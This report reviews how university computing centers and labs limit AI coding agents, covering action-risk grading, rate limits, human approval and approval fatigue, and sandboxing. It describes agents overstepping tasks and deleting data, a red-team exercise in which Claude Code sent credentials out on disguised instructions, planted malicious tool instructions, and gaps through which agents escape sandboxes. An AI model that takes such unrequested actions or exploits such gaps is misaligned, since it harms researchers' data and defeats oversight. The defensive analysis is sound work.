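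The estimate fails when a single command can do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of the raw data or injecting the last of a sample. A limit of one deletion an hour would not prevent that data loss. Rate and time no longer matter in these cases, so the estimate depends only on the harm per action, which may have no sensible monetary value.

The estimate also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of actions, but a scheduler that easily handles one agent sending frequent requests may stall with fifty. Nobody knows how many minutes to enter for mistakes that go unnoticed. The estimate is most useful for setting limits on small, repeated, visible harms.

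### Published ways of grading actions

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes the longest published list, with twelve classes of action ordered by reversibility and consequence. The last column of the table adds rough laboratory counterparts.

| Class | Reversibility in the finance scheme | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Not applicable | Read a result file |
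| A2 Analyze or compute | Not applicable | Fit a curve in memory |
| A3 Draft for a person | Full | Draft a job script |
| A4 Recommend or route | Full | Suggest the next sample |
| A5 Write internally | Reversible | Add a note to the lab notebook |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Semi-reversible | Merge a change into a shared script |
| A7 Communicate externally | Hard to reverse | Email a collaborator |
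| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Partial | Book instrument time that can still be canceled |
| A9 Move funds | Irreversible | Pay for reagents |
| A10 File with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect | Report the use of a controlled chemical |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Irreversible, and amplifies risk | Change who can read a project |
| A12 Delegate or create agents | Amplifies risk | Start a sub-agent |

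A laboratory can't adopt the list as it stands, because the list has no class for deleting data or moving equipment. Deleting a result file would probably fall under A5, which is labelled reversible. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that experts in other fields would need to work out the details.

The scheme ranks changing permissions and creating agents at the top, above moving money, because they increase what an agent can do next. It requires a statement of the permitted and prohibited classes of action for each deployment, and treats that statement as false if the agent's actual permissions go beyond the permitted set. By that standard, an inventory that lists deletion as blocked is wrong if the account can still delete.

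*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives network operators a much shorter grading. It divides repairs into low-risk ones, which have a well-tested rollback, and high-risk ones, such as changes to a database's structure, broad policy changes and permanent configuration edits. The grading is quick to apply, but it depends mostly on whether the rollback has been well tested. For example, canceling a submitted job looks like a rollback, but it doesn't return the computing time already used.

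Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, calculate a score instead. Their system, GuardedAct, simulates each repair an agent proposes for a failing online service and estimates its "blast radius," *B*. This is the sum, over all services within three links of the target, of each one's share of traffic multiplied by the fraction of the simulated time it would spend degraded. The system then computes

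**rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)**

where *B*max is the largest blast radius among the current proposals and *r* is how easily that type of action can be undone, from 0.10 for restarting a service to 0.90 for rolling back a configuration. Repairs that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.9, so it always runs. A restart runs only if its blast radius is at most 44% of the largest. The weakness is that *B*max depends on the other proposals, so a harmful restart can pass because something worse is on the list. A laboratory borrowing the idea should compare against a fixed amount of harm.

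Of these schemes, only Waghmare and Sufi's explicitly grades physical actions. Its five classes run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). An agent may take R0 actions freely. It may also take R1 actions, which it can fully undo, as long as it reports them. R2 actions, which someone can compensate for at a known cost, need approval or an agreed budget. Changes to physical state are R3, "hard to recover," and the agent must ask every time. It may never take R4 actions on its own. If the R3 rule were applied literally to the X-ray microscope at Argonne, where one request can call for about 10,000 measurements, a single scan could need thousands of approvals.

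Assigning the classes takes judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools using an AI's suggestions, the ratings matched the scheme's draft labels for only 75, and most of the rest were stricter than the draft labels. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, so it helps to record the reason beside each rating.

### Making a verdict depend on what has happened

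These gradings mostly attach a verdict to a type of action. Iyer and Babu let it change as the task proceeds, by hiding risky tools from the agent until certain facts are established. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level (low, medium or high) and its authorization variables. If *R* is the set of required facts, α the set of authorization variables and *s* everything established so far, a medium- or high-risk tool can appear only when

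***R* ⊆ *s* and α ⊆ *s***

The tool must also be part of a sequence of steps that leads to the goal. For example, a tool for sending email stays hidden until *s* contains "recipient confirmed." If no trusted step can supply a missing authorization, the system blocks the action and asks for a person.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorized it, and planted three versions of a malicious instruction in each. With a filter that considered only whether a tool was useful, all seven language models called the attacker's chosen tool in 25% of trials. With the authorization rule, none did, which follows from the design because the server won't run an unauthorized tool. The models still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool.

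The method doesn't prevent wrong parameters or misuse once a tool is available, and it fails if an attacker can forge the authorization. The benchmark also treats reading a file as the step that establishes approval to delete it, which is far too weak for research data. For the chromatograph, "tray confirmed" could unlock injection, provided that a barcode reader or a person supplies the confirmation. If the agent could take it from a text file, anyone able to edit that file could authorize an injection.

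### Forms of restriction

At least seven kinds of limit fall between permitting an action and blocking it. A *parameter cap* limits the size of one action, such as the volume of an injection. A *rate limit* restricts how often the agent acts, and a *budget* restricts the total. A *narrower target* reduces what the action can reach. A *delay* leaves time to cancel, which helps only if someone is notified. A *soft delete* moves files to a holding area and removes them later. *Approval* makes the agent wait for a person to approve the action.

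A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given period, while a budget caps the total. Malhotra favors rate limits that refill, because routine work can continue without anyone granting more access. After the cleanup accident, a neighboring team capped deletions per hour for each kind of resource and each area of the cluster. People can override the cap, but not from inside an agent's session. Samples and computing allocations don't refill, so they need a budget as well, because a limit of 10 node-hours per hour still allows 240 a day. Both kinds of limit must count by an identity that the agent can't change, or the agent could start again under a new name.

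| Effect class | Restrictions that suit it |
|---|---|
| Read | Narrower target and a depth limit on searches; a rate limit on queries |
| Write | Narrower target, with a saved copy of whatever the agent changes |
| Delete | Soft delete and a rate limit; approval for anything the agent didn't create |
| Execute | Caps on nodes and hours per job, and a budget for the whole task |
| Network | A short list of permitted destinations; a delay or approval for messages to people |
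| Physical | Parameter caps and a budget per sample; approval where a sample is irreplaceable |

Requiring human approval can restrict almost any action, and some centers rely on it heavily. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, for instance, requires approval for every command an agent executes. But approval takes people's time and attention, so it makes most sense where a limit that needs less oversight can't make the worst possible result acceptable.

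Restrictions should be based on what an action does rather than the name of the command. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO* includes sample settings for Claude Code that deny recursive deletion and access to key files, make the agent ask before running certain commands that publish or install software, and leave the list of permitted network destinations empty. These settings also let the agent write files freely, so it could still destroy a result by overwriting it with an empty file. A laboratory that adapted them would need to restrict where the agent can write.

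### Verdicts for the example inventory

The chromatography agent has to measure 24 samples and analyze the results. The decisions below assume that the researcher already has a suitable method and analysis script, and that each analysis needs one node for less than an hour. The example, including its limits, is hypothetical.

| | Action | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read instrument status and results | Permit status; restrict results to the researcher's runs | Copies of colleagues' data would go to the model's provider |
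| 2 | Inject samples | Restrict: the researcher's 24 vials, one method, 5 microliters, two injections per vial | Nobody can put a sample back |
| 3 | Edit a saved method | Block | The task doesn't need it, and a small error would be quiet |
| 4 | Stop the current run | Restrict to runs the agent started | It could ruin a colleague's measurement |
| 5 | Wash the column and stop the pumps | Restrict: only after the agent's batch, with the instrument idle; no approval | Waiting is the greater danger |
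| 6 | Read files | Restrict to this task's data and script; no keys | The other project is irrelevant, and contents go to the provider |
| 7 | Create or overwrite files | Restrict to a new working directory | Colleagues run the shared scripts |
| 8 | Delete files | Restrict to soft deletion of files the agent created | The project has no backup |
| 9 | Submit jobs | Restrict: the existing script, 1 node, 1 hour, 30 jobs in total | A job can do anything the account can |
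| 10 | Query the job queue | Restrict to once every 5 minutes | Frequent queries slow the scheduler for everyone |
| 11 | Cancel jobs | Restrict to jobs the agent submitted | Other jobs may hold unsaved results |
| 12 | Install packages | Block; the researcher installs them beforehand | Outside code would run with the account's permissions |
| 13 | Schedule a repeating command | Block | It outlasts the session, and the task doesn't need it |

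The inventory covers far more actions than the task requires, so few are permitted unconditionally. The limits still let the agent repeat work when something routine goes wrong. Two injections per vial allow it to repeat every measurement once, and 30 jobs allow six repeats. Those jobs can use at most 30 node-hours, compared with 9,600 before the limits.

Row 9 matters most, because a job script that the agent wrote itself could get around the limits in the other rows. The agent may therefore choose only which result file the existing script analyzes, and can't edit the script. A general shell would also let the agent bypass these limits, so enforcing the table requires either replacing the shell with narrower tools or restricting what the shell can reach.

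A settings file may not be enough to limit what agents do. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that the center stopped distributing permission files for agents because users install and configure their own harnesses, which a system-wide file doesn't reliably control.

### Two difficult cases

Permitting an agent to delete its user's own scratch files is risky, even though the files are temporary and the center may delete them anyway. Scratch space may hold the only copy of last night's results, or files that a running job still needs. A delete command built from an empty variable can also match far more files than intended, as in Malhotra's example. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* describes a Claude Code mode that runs the delete command inside the project folder without asking.

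The safest workable rule is probably to let the agent delete files that it created during the current task, naming each one instead of using a pattern, after checking that no job needs them. Deleting older files should require approval. Moving files to a holding folder for a week instead makes mistakes recoverable, but it doesn't free any space, which is often the reason for deleting them. If the disk is full, the researcher can look through the folder and empty it early.

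A motor move can be hard to judge because the same command may be safe at one moment and destructive at the next. Imagine a detector that travels along a 300-millimeter rail. It can always move over the first 180 millimeters, but beyond that it hits the sample holder unless the holder is retracted. Permitting the whole range risks a collision, and moving the detector back wouldn't undo the damage. Blocking everything past 180 millimeters prevents close-range measurements.

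Splitting the action in two solves most of the problem. The agent may move the detector freely from 0 to 180 millimeters, and beyond 180 millimeters only while a sensor detects that the holder is retracted. This condition works like an authorization variable, except that it can become false after it has been checked. The system therefore has to check it when the move starts and keep checking until the move ends, ideally in the motor's own controller. If there is no sensor, a person has to check that the holder is retracted.

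### What over-blocking costs

Strict limits on an agent can reduce harm, but they also block some useful work. Cai and colleagues measured this trade-off by raising the minimum score a repair needed to run without review from 0.3 to 0.9. The share of trials with harm fell from 12% to under 2%, but successful recoveries fell from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%. Recovery had to happen within five minutes, so waiting for a reviewer could cause it to fail. Cai and colleagues recommend a minimum score between 0.55 and 0.70, where harm stayed below 4% and people handled between 28% and 50% of the actions. These figures come from five kinds of fault in one test application, and a laboratory with nobody on duty at night would face a different trade-off.

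Grading actions in more detail doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that their detailed rules would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times for a simple rule that distinguished only reads from writes. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. The detailed rules flagged all 29 attack actions that could be identified in other runs, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but the whole difference came from treating web pages as a possible route for leaking data.

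Some over-blocking results from poor configuration. Iyer and Babu's system weighs the length of each path to the goal against its risk. When they set the weight on risk too low, the system kept choosing a short route through a tool that its own authorization rule then blocked, and it failed half of the tasks that needed authorization. Raising the weight fixed the problem without exposing any unauthorized tools.

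In the chromatography example, requiring approval for every injection would mean up to 48 requests over 12 hours. A researcher who got tired of them might well give the agent an account with broader permissions. Requiring approval for the final wash would be worse, because if the batch finished at 3 a.m., the salty solvent would sit in the column until somebody woke up and answered the request.

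## The case for human approval of each consequential action

Despite these drawbacks, several university computing centers want a person to see each consequential command before an agent runs it. One reason is that agents are less predictable than ordinary scripts. An agent given the same request twice may issue different commands, so a researcher can't rely on a single test. The University of Arizona adds that an agent's behavior can be difficult to reconstruct after an incident. If a directory disappears, the logs may show which command deleted it but not why the agent chose that command. Asking the agent may not help. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that an agent's explanation may not reflect its actual reasoning, and that the agent faces no consequences for a bad answer.

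RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, Purdue's rules for agents on its clusters, makes users accountable for an agent's commands exactly as if they had typed them. Pennock (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about scientific papers in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, arguing that agents can't be morally responsible for research, so the scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the work. If researchers have to answer for a command, it seems reasonable to give them a chance to refuse it.

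But accountability alone doesn't require approval of every command. A professor answers for a graduate student's work without watching each step. The case for supervising agents more closely also depends on how much damage they can do before anyone notices. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that risks to people grow as users give an agent more control.

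### The University of Arizona's rules

Arizona has the most detailed rules of this kind. The University of Arizona sorts uses of AI on its supercomputers into three groups.

| Status | Use |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Conventional machine learning; running language models and chatbots; coding assistants that suggest or edit code under supervision |
| Permitted with restrictions | Agents that execute commands after the user has reviewed and approved them |
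| Prohibited | Agents that submit or operate jobs independently; unattended control of commands, files or computing resources; autonomous loops; autonomous use of sub-agents; heavy computation by agents on login nodes; unsupervised destructive operations |

A researcher may run a large language model on the cluster like any other program, but the rules for agents apply once the model can execute commands. Likewise, a coding assistant counts as an agent once it can run commands or submit jobs independently.

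The ban on autonomous workflows has the widest effect. It covers any agent that acts repeatedly, without individual approval, until it reaches a goal the user has set. One of the university's examples is an agent that edits code, runs it, evaluates the result and tries again, which is how many people use coding agents. Telling the agent in a prompt to be careful doesn't count as oversight. A researcher whose simulation failed overnight could still ask an agent for help, but would have to approve the command that reads the log, supervise the edit to the job script and approve the resubmission.

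The university also lists actions that an agent must never have unsupervised authority to take:

- deleting files or modifying them recursively
- changing file ownership or permissions
- creating processes rapidly
- submitting large numbers of jobs
- changing the scheduler's settings or the way it works
- making sweeping changes to storage that a project or several users share
- sending out research data that is protected or restricted
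- doing anything else that could impair the infrastructure or other users' work

The list mostly covers large, conspicuous harms. Overwriting a single result file isn't on it, although that could destroy months of work, but the general requirement for approval would still apply.

The scope of that requirement is less clear. The short version of the rules requires approval for any system command, while the full policy requires explicit approval for "consequential" commands, those that affect jobs, processes, data, permissions or system resources. The difference matters because agents spend much of their time running harmless commands, such as listing a small directory.

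Staff may immediately terminate an agent and its jobs if the activity looks like that of an unsupervised agent, even before they can tell what the user intended. They contact the user afterward when practical. Researchers can lose access to the system for repeated or significant violations. The university needs some power of this kind because users give approval inside the harness, where the center generally can't observe it. But staff who judge by the pattern of activity could also stop a harmless script that submits jobs quickly.

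### Rules at other centers

NSF NCAR takes a milder approach. It tells users not to turn on automatic acceptance on shared systems, which lets an assistant run commands without asking. A person reviewing commands could catch a runaway loop of job submissions, a recursive deletion or a job that would use up much of the project's allocation. NCAR also asks users to review job scripts, and to contact its help desk before letting an assistant run a large experiment.

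The University of Wisconsin–Madison's Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) tells users to review commands before an agent executes them and not to leave agents unattended for long periods. Agents may help prepare and troubleshoot jobs but may not run the scientific work directly. CHTC warns that "The agent did it" is no defense if an agent deletes data or exposes a password.

*Coding Agents*, from the University of Utah's Center for High Performance Computing, bans autonomous agents such as OpenClaw on all the center's systems. It permits only approved agents, currently Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, which users should load from the center's software modules. Tool servers, sub-agents and add-on skills that can execute code also need the center's approval. Users must approve each command and should not approve any that could be destructive or reach other people's data. No outside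 AI tools are allowed in the center's environment for sensitive data.

This division of work is sensible because staff can examine a tool server once for everyone, while the researcher can better judge whether a command suits the experiment. In *Coding Agents at CHPC*, a presentation for the center's users, Claridge warns that an agent may misunderstand what the scientist wants and still produce commands that run correctly.

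Purdue sounds more welcoming. *Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026), a talk by one of its AI scientists, describes the center's approach as "Proactive engagement, not prohibition." The difference is smaller in practice, since Purdue also advises users to review every command it classes as operations.

### What scientists want to check

Scientists worry about more than dangerous commands. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops open models and scientific software, interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. It recruited them from a network built during earlier survey work and asked where they would welcome agents, what could go wrong and what safeguards they would need.

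Several participants checked AI-generated answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favored hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they requested, and which files and data it opened. Approving commands helps with the last of these, because the user can see which files the agent asks to open. It does little about omitted sources, because the user gets no prompt about a paper the agent never looked for.

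The participants disagreed about what to keep under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). One biologist wouldn't use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if reviewers used AI on other people's unpublished work. Ai2 also interviewed an early-career biologist who limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later. Few of these boundaries depend much on whether a command is destructive.

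Ai2 calls the study exploratory. A sample of 17 people can reveal concerns that a computing center has overlooked, but it can't establish how common they are. Even in a random sample, a view held by 3 of 17 people could be held by anywhere from about 4% to 43% of scientists. This sample wasn't random, all the participants were in the United States, and some of their answers were about systems more autonomous than any they had used.

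### How carefully people review requests

Approval protects a system only if the person reads the request. NERSC warns of approval fatigue, in which an agent asks approval for so many routine actions that its requests stop serving as a warning. Several 2026 measurements suggest that the problem is serious.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment and promotes a mode in which an automated classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

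Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no data of their own to lose. A researcher whose only copy of a dataset was at risk would probably check more carefully. Still, fatigue is only part of the explanation, because only 17% of testers rejected the dangerous command even near the start of a session. Willison, a software developer and blogger, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior but notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic itself recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

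People did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

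These conditions were unusually favorable. Each prompt described the action in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third should have been refused. On a cluster, prompts are often technical and numerous, and dangerous ones are rare. Even in the simulation, 30 of the 34 participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

Reviewers can become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest. Comments per review fell by 22%, and the share of reviews that formally asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, however, which would justify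 some of the extra trust.

Carefully reviewing an agent's code and carefully reviewing its actions also turn out to be separate habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports, but developers have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

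### Requests that are hard to judge

Some requests are hard to judge even for an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. In one prompt, the agent asked for permission to run *python3 setup.py*. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. Job submissions are hard to judge for the same reason, so a reviewer needs to read the script as well as the line that submits it.

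People also disagree about what is risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among reviewers who had labeled 125 agent actions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A harness therefore has no undisputed list of actions to submit for human approval.

The speed of AI agents is a stronger reason to require approval than to forgo it. NERSC notes that an unrestricted agent can cause accidental damage much faster than a person can intervene, so watching the agent work isn't enough. An agent that must get approval first will wait for as long as the user needs to review the action.

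### Fewer and clearer requests

Supporters of approval can answer much of this criticism by asking less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a model of reviewer fatigue to show that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. The reason is easiest to see in a simple calculation:

**share of dangerous actions stopped = share that trigger a request × share of those requests refused**

If a harness asks for approval of every action and its user refuses only 5% of dangerous requests late in the session, as Anthropic's testers did, it stops only 5% of dangerous actions at that point. A more selective harness might fail to ask about a tenth of dangerous actions but ask so seldom that the user still refuses 17% of the rest, which would stop about 15%. This estimate assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline in refusals. Even 15% is poor, so asking less often is not enough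 unless people also read the remaining requests more carefully.

The chromatography agent shows how many approval requests a harness could avoid. Measuring 24 samples takes six hours. Requiring approval for every command would mean 144 requests: 24 to inject a sample, 24 to submit a job, 24 to read a result and 72 to check the queue every five minutes. Requiring it only for injections and jobs would leave 48, which is still close to the point where Anthropic's testers did worst. If the limits described earlier are already in force, the harness could request approval only for exceptions, such as a third injection from the same vial.

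USC CARC has built a selective system of this kind for its clusters. File edits and routine commands run without interruption, but the agent has to ask before it submits a job or sends code to an outside repository. The user sees the whole job script before approving it. The harness blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's project directory without requesting approval, even where file permissions would allow them. Users can't turn off the prompts in the supported software, although they could install their own copy.

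Requests should also show what an action will do. In Malhotra's cleanup accident, a prompt that listed the roughly 200 workloads to be deleted would have made the missing filter hard to overlook. A request to run a job should give the most node-hours it could use, and a request to make an edit should include a diff, which shows the lines that would change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though those developers may just be more careful.

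NERSC recommends reviewing a plan before the agent starts, and people seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't prove that they notice more dangers. But a plan lets a researcher object to the whole approach, which is hard to do from a single command.

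Grouping similar requests would reduce the number further, and a facility could even give one approval for many measurements. Yan's experiment suggests some caution about broad groups. Another 35 participants chose "allow," "ask" or "never" in advance for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw fewer prompts, about 11 on average, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the excessive activity than people who reviewed each action. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, only 15 were allowed automatically. The participants had chosen "ask" for most categories and approved the other 133 themselves. Yan's results don't explain why they were more lenient. A group of 24 injections with the same method and volume is much safer to approve than a category like "delete something," which could include both a temporary file and the only copy of a result.

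Even better requests have to wait when nobody is awake to answer them. If a simulation runs out of memory at 1 a.m., an agent under Arizona's rules can't try again until the researcher approves, perhaps eight hours later. Some companies let agents work overnight and have people review the results in the morning. Anthropic names Nuro, a developer of self-driving vehicles, as one. Reviewing afterward suits code changes, which a person can reject before anyone uses them, but it can't bring back a deleted directory or a used sample.

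Arizona's users may have a partial alternative. The ban applies to workflows in which an AI agent decides what to do next, so it presumably doesn't cover an ordinary script that restarts a failed job from its last saved state with more memory. A researcher could read and approve such a script before going home. The script would handle only the failures somebody had anticipated, whereas an agent might also handle others.

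## The case for confining the agent and letting it act inside

An agent can also work through the night without approval if it cannot reach anything that a mistake could seriously damage. Confinement, or sandboxing, aims to make this possible. The facility or the researcher sets technical limits on the files, processes and network addresses an agent can use, then lets it do routine work within them without approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, contrasts this with supervision, in which people watch what the agent does instead of limiting what it is able to do.

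The main advantage of confinement is that it works whatever the reason for a bad command. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included sending stored credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards in the model rely on the user's intentions, and here the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials or to the outside address would have prevented the theft.

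Confinement also reduces interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would have 8, which should reduce approval fatigue. The figure does not measure whether sandboxing reduced accidents.

OpenAI (2026) describes similar rules for its own staff in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The company doesn't allow Codex's full-access mode. A second agent reviews requests to go outside the sandbox and can approve low-risk ones without interrupting the user.

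### How the boundaries work

Giving the agent its own account separates it most clearly from the researcher. *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide to sandboxing agents on research clusters, presented as its author's personal analysis, gives the example of a user called alice whose agent runs as alice_ai. The operating system treats them as separate users, so the agent can't read alice's private keys, but alice can read whatever the agent writes. The scheduler can limit the agent's account separately, for example to 64 processors and 10 running jobs, and the system's logs can record the agent's activity separately from alice's. The drawback is that every agent needs groups, file permissions and scheduler accounts, which take work to set up.

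Without a second account, Linux can still restrict what a program can see. A namespace is a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a group of processes its own version of something the machine normally shares, such as the directory tree, the list of running processes or the network connections. Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces without administrator rights. Anthropic uses it for Claude Code's shell commands on Linux. Suppose an agent wants to run an analysis script:

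1. The harness starts the command through Bubblewrap instead of running it directly.
2. Bubblewrap creates a view of the file system in which the command can write only to the working directory and a temporary directory. The rest is mounted read-only, so attempts to change it fail even if the user's account owns the files.
3. Bubblewrap also puts the command in a network namespace with no outside connection. The only way out is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each hostname against an allowlist of permitted ones.
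4. The script starts inside these limits, and every program it starts inherits them.

The script inherits the limits, so they apply to everything it does, which a check in the harness can't achieve. If the script tries to delete a thousand files outside the working directory, every deletion fails.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere could alter the system to regain network access.

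Containers, which package a program with the software it needs, use some of the same kernel features, but a container isn't automatically a sandbox. Apptainer, the standard container software on research clusters, is designed to make software run the same way on different machines. By default, it shares the user's home directory, the network and the list of processes with the host, according to *Sandbox vs. Apptainer Containers*. An agent inside such a container could delete the user's files.

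None of these boundaries stops a program from using up a node's memory. Linux control groups can cap the memory, processor time and number of processes available to a group of programs, and Slurm can use them to limit a job to the resources it requested.

Facilities should also check what a sandbox covers. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. The harness's own file-editing tools and any local tool servers run outside it, under separate permission rules or with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless somebody has changed the settings. A facility that relies on the sandbox should configure the agent not to start without it. Running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine puts the remaining tools behind a boundary too.

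### NERSC's three modes

To explain confinement to its users, NERSC describes three modes that most coding agents offer in some form. Its guide for its main supercomputer, *Getting started with Codex on Perlmutter*, gives the exact limits for Codex.

| Mode | What the agent can do | NERSC's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Inspect files without changing any | Use when the agent only needs to examine a project |
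| Workspace-write | Also change files in the working directory and temporary directories; network off unless the user turns it on | Use for routine work on projects under version control |
| Full access | Anything the user's account can do | Avoid, except inside an isolated container |

NERSC distinguishes these sandbox modes, which determine what is technically possible, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Users set the two separately. Codex can ask before every command that isn't a known safe read, ask only when it needs to cross the sandbox's boundary, or never ask. If it is set never to ask, the agent in workspace-write mode does what it can inside the boundary and goes no further, but in full-access mode it would have neither technical limits nor supervision.

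NERSC relies less on confinement than its supporters might like. It recommends that Codex ask permission whenever it needs to leave the workspace. NERSC's *Getting started with Claude Code on Perlmutter* recommends that users keep Claude Code in manual mode, where it asks before modifying anything, and treats the sandbox as an additional layer of protection.

Workspace-write mode protects only files outside the workspace, so when an agent has to change files in shared project storage, NERSC advises users to copy them to a new directory in their home or scratch space and start the agent there. The agent can still read the shared originals, so users don't have to copy large datasets that it only needs to consult. Even if the agent ruins everything in its directory, the project still has the originals.

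NERSC also advises saving versions often. Codex keeps a project's version history read-only in this mode, so a sandboxed command that damages a file can't also erase the earlier versions. The user has to save new versions or approve the agent's requests to save them.

NERSC suggests that users who want to run an agent in full-access mode, without prompts, do so in a container that has no network connection and can only read shared data. The harness must then run outside the container or use a model on the same machine, because it can't reach a remote model without a network.

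Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California has built a tighter sandbox called Blackhole. NERSC's recommended mode lets an agent read whatever its user can, but Blackhole limits the agent to listed directories and will not start in the top level of a user's home directory. By default, the agent can connect only to the services that supply its model. Connecting to any other address requires an exception, which the laboratory's security officers can grant to one user or a group. LLNL advises users to download software and code before starting the agent, or to fetch anything they forgot from a second terminal outside the sandbox.

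Sandboxes can also have faults. NERSC found that recent versions of Codex had a bug in how the sandbox interacts with NERSC's file systems, and told users to install an older version until OpenAI fixed it. A center that relies on a sandbox therefore has to test it on its own storage, and again after updates.

### The University of Southern California's safety layer

USC CARC puts most of its limits in the harness. It installs them in a system directory on the login and compute nodes of its two clusters, Discovery and Endeavour. They take effect without any setup when a user starts Claude Code or Codex.

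The first part is a rules file that the model reads in every session. It covers the location and purpose of each file system, how login nodes differ from compute nodes, how to check a Slurm account before submitting a job, and which directories to leave alone. USC CARC calls the file guidance because nothing forces the model to follow it.

The second part is a fixed list of actions to allow, ask about or deny. For example, the agent may not read the user's private SSH keys or write to system files. The administrator's account (root) owns the list, so users of the supported software can't loosen it.

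A fixed list can't adapt much to circumstances, so the third part is a script that runs before each shell or file action. It checks the command or path, then blocks the action, allows it or asks the user, and records the decision in an audit log.

Suppose an agent on a login node is testing a large parallel simulation. The rules file already includes an instruction to run heavy work elsewhere. If the agent tries to start the simulation with *mpirun* anyway, the script checks the command and the machine, blocks the launch and returns a message to move the work into a Slurm allocation. An ordinary *python script.py* could run for a second or a day, so the user gets a prompt instead.

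The agent next writes a job script and tries to submit it with *sbatch*. Before approving it, the user can check the account to be charged, the group of nodes the job will use and the amount of resources it requests. The safety script doesn't examine the commands inside the running job.

Later the disk fills up, and the agent tries to delete a directory that belongs to another research group. The same command would be acceptable in the user's own directory, so a rule based only on the command would have to block both deletions or allow both. The script checks the target and blocks the deletion, even if the file permissions allow it.

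USC CARC first tested the script with an automated program that sent it hundreds of invented tool calls, without running any of them, and checked that it blocked, allowed or asked about each one as expected. Then, during a maintenance window, staff ran the agents through more than 60 real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules based on the results.

That is more testing than most centers describe, and trying real agents on the real system was especially worthwhile. But the staff chose the scenarios and used them to improve the rules, so the tests don't measure the error rate for requests nobody anticipated. Even if 60 randomly chosen scenarios had all gone well, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%.

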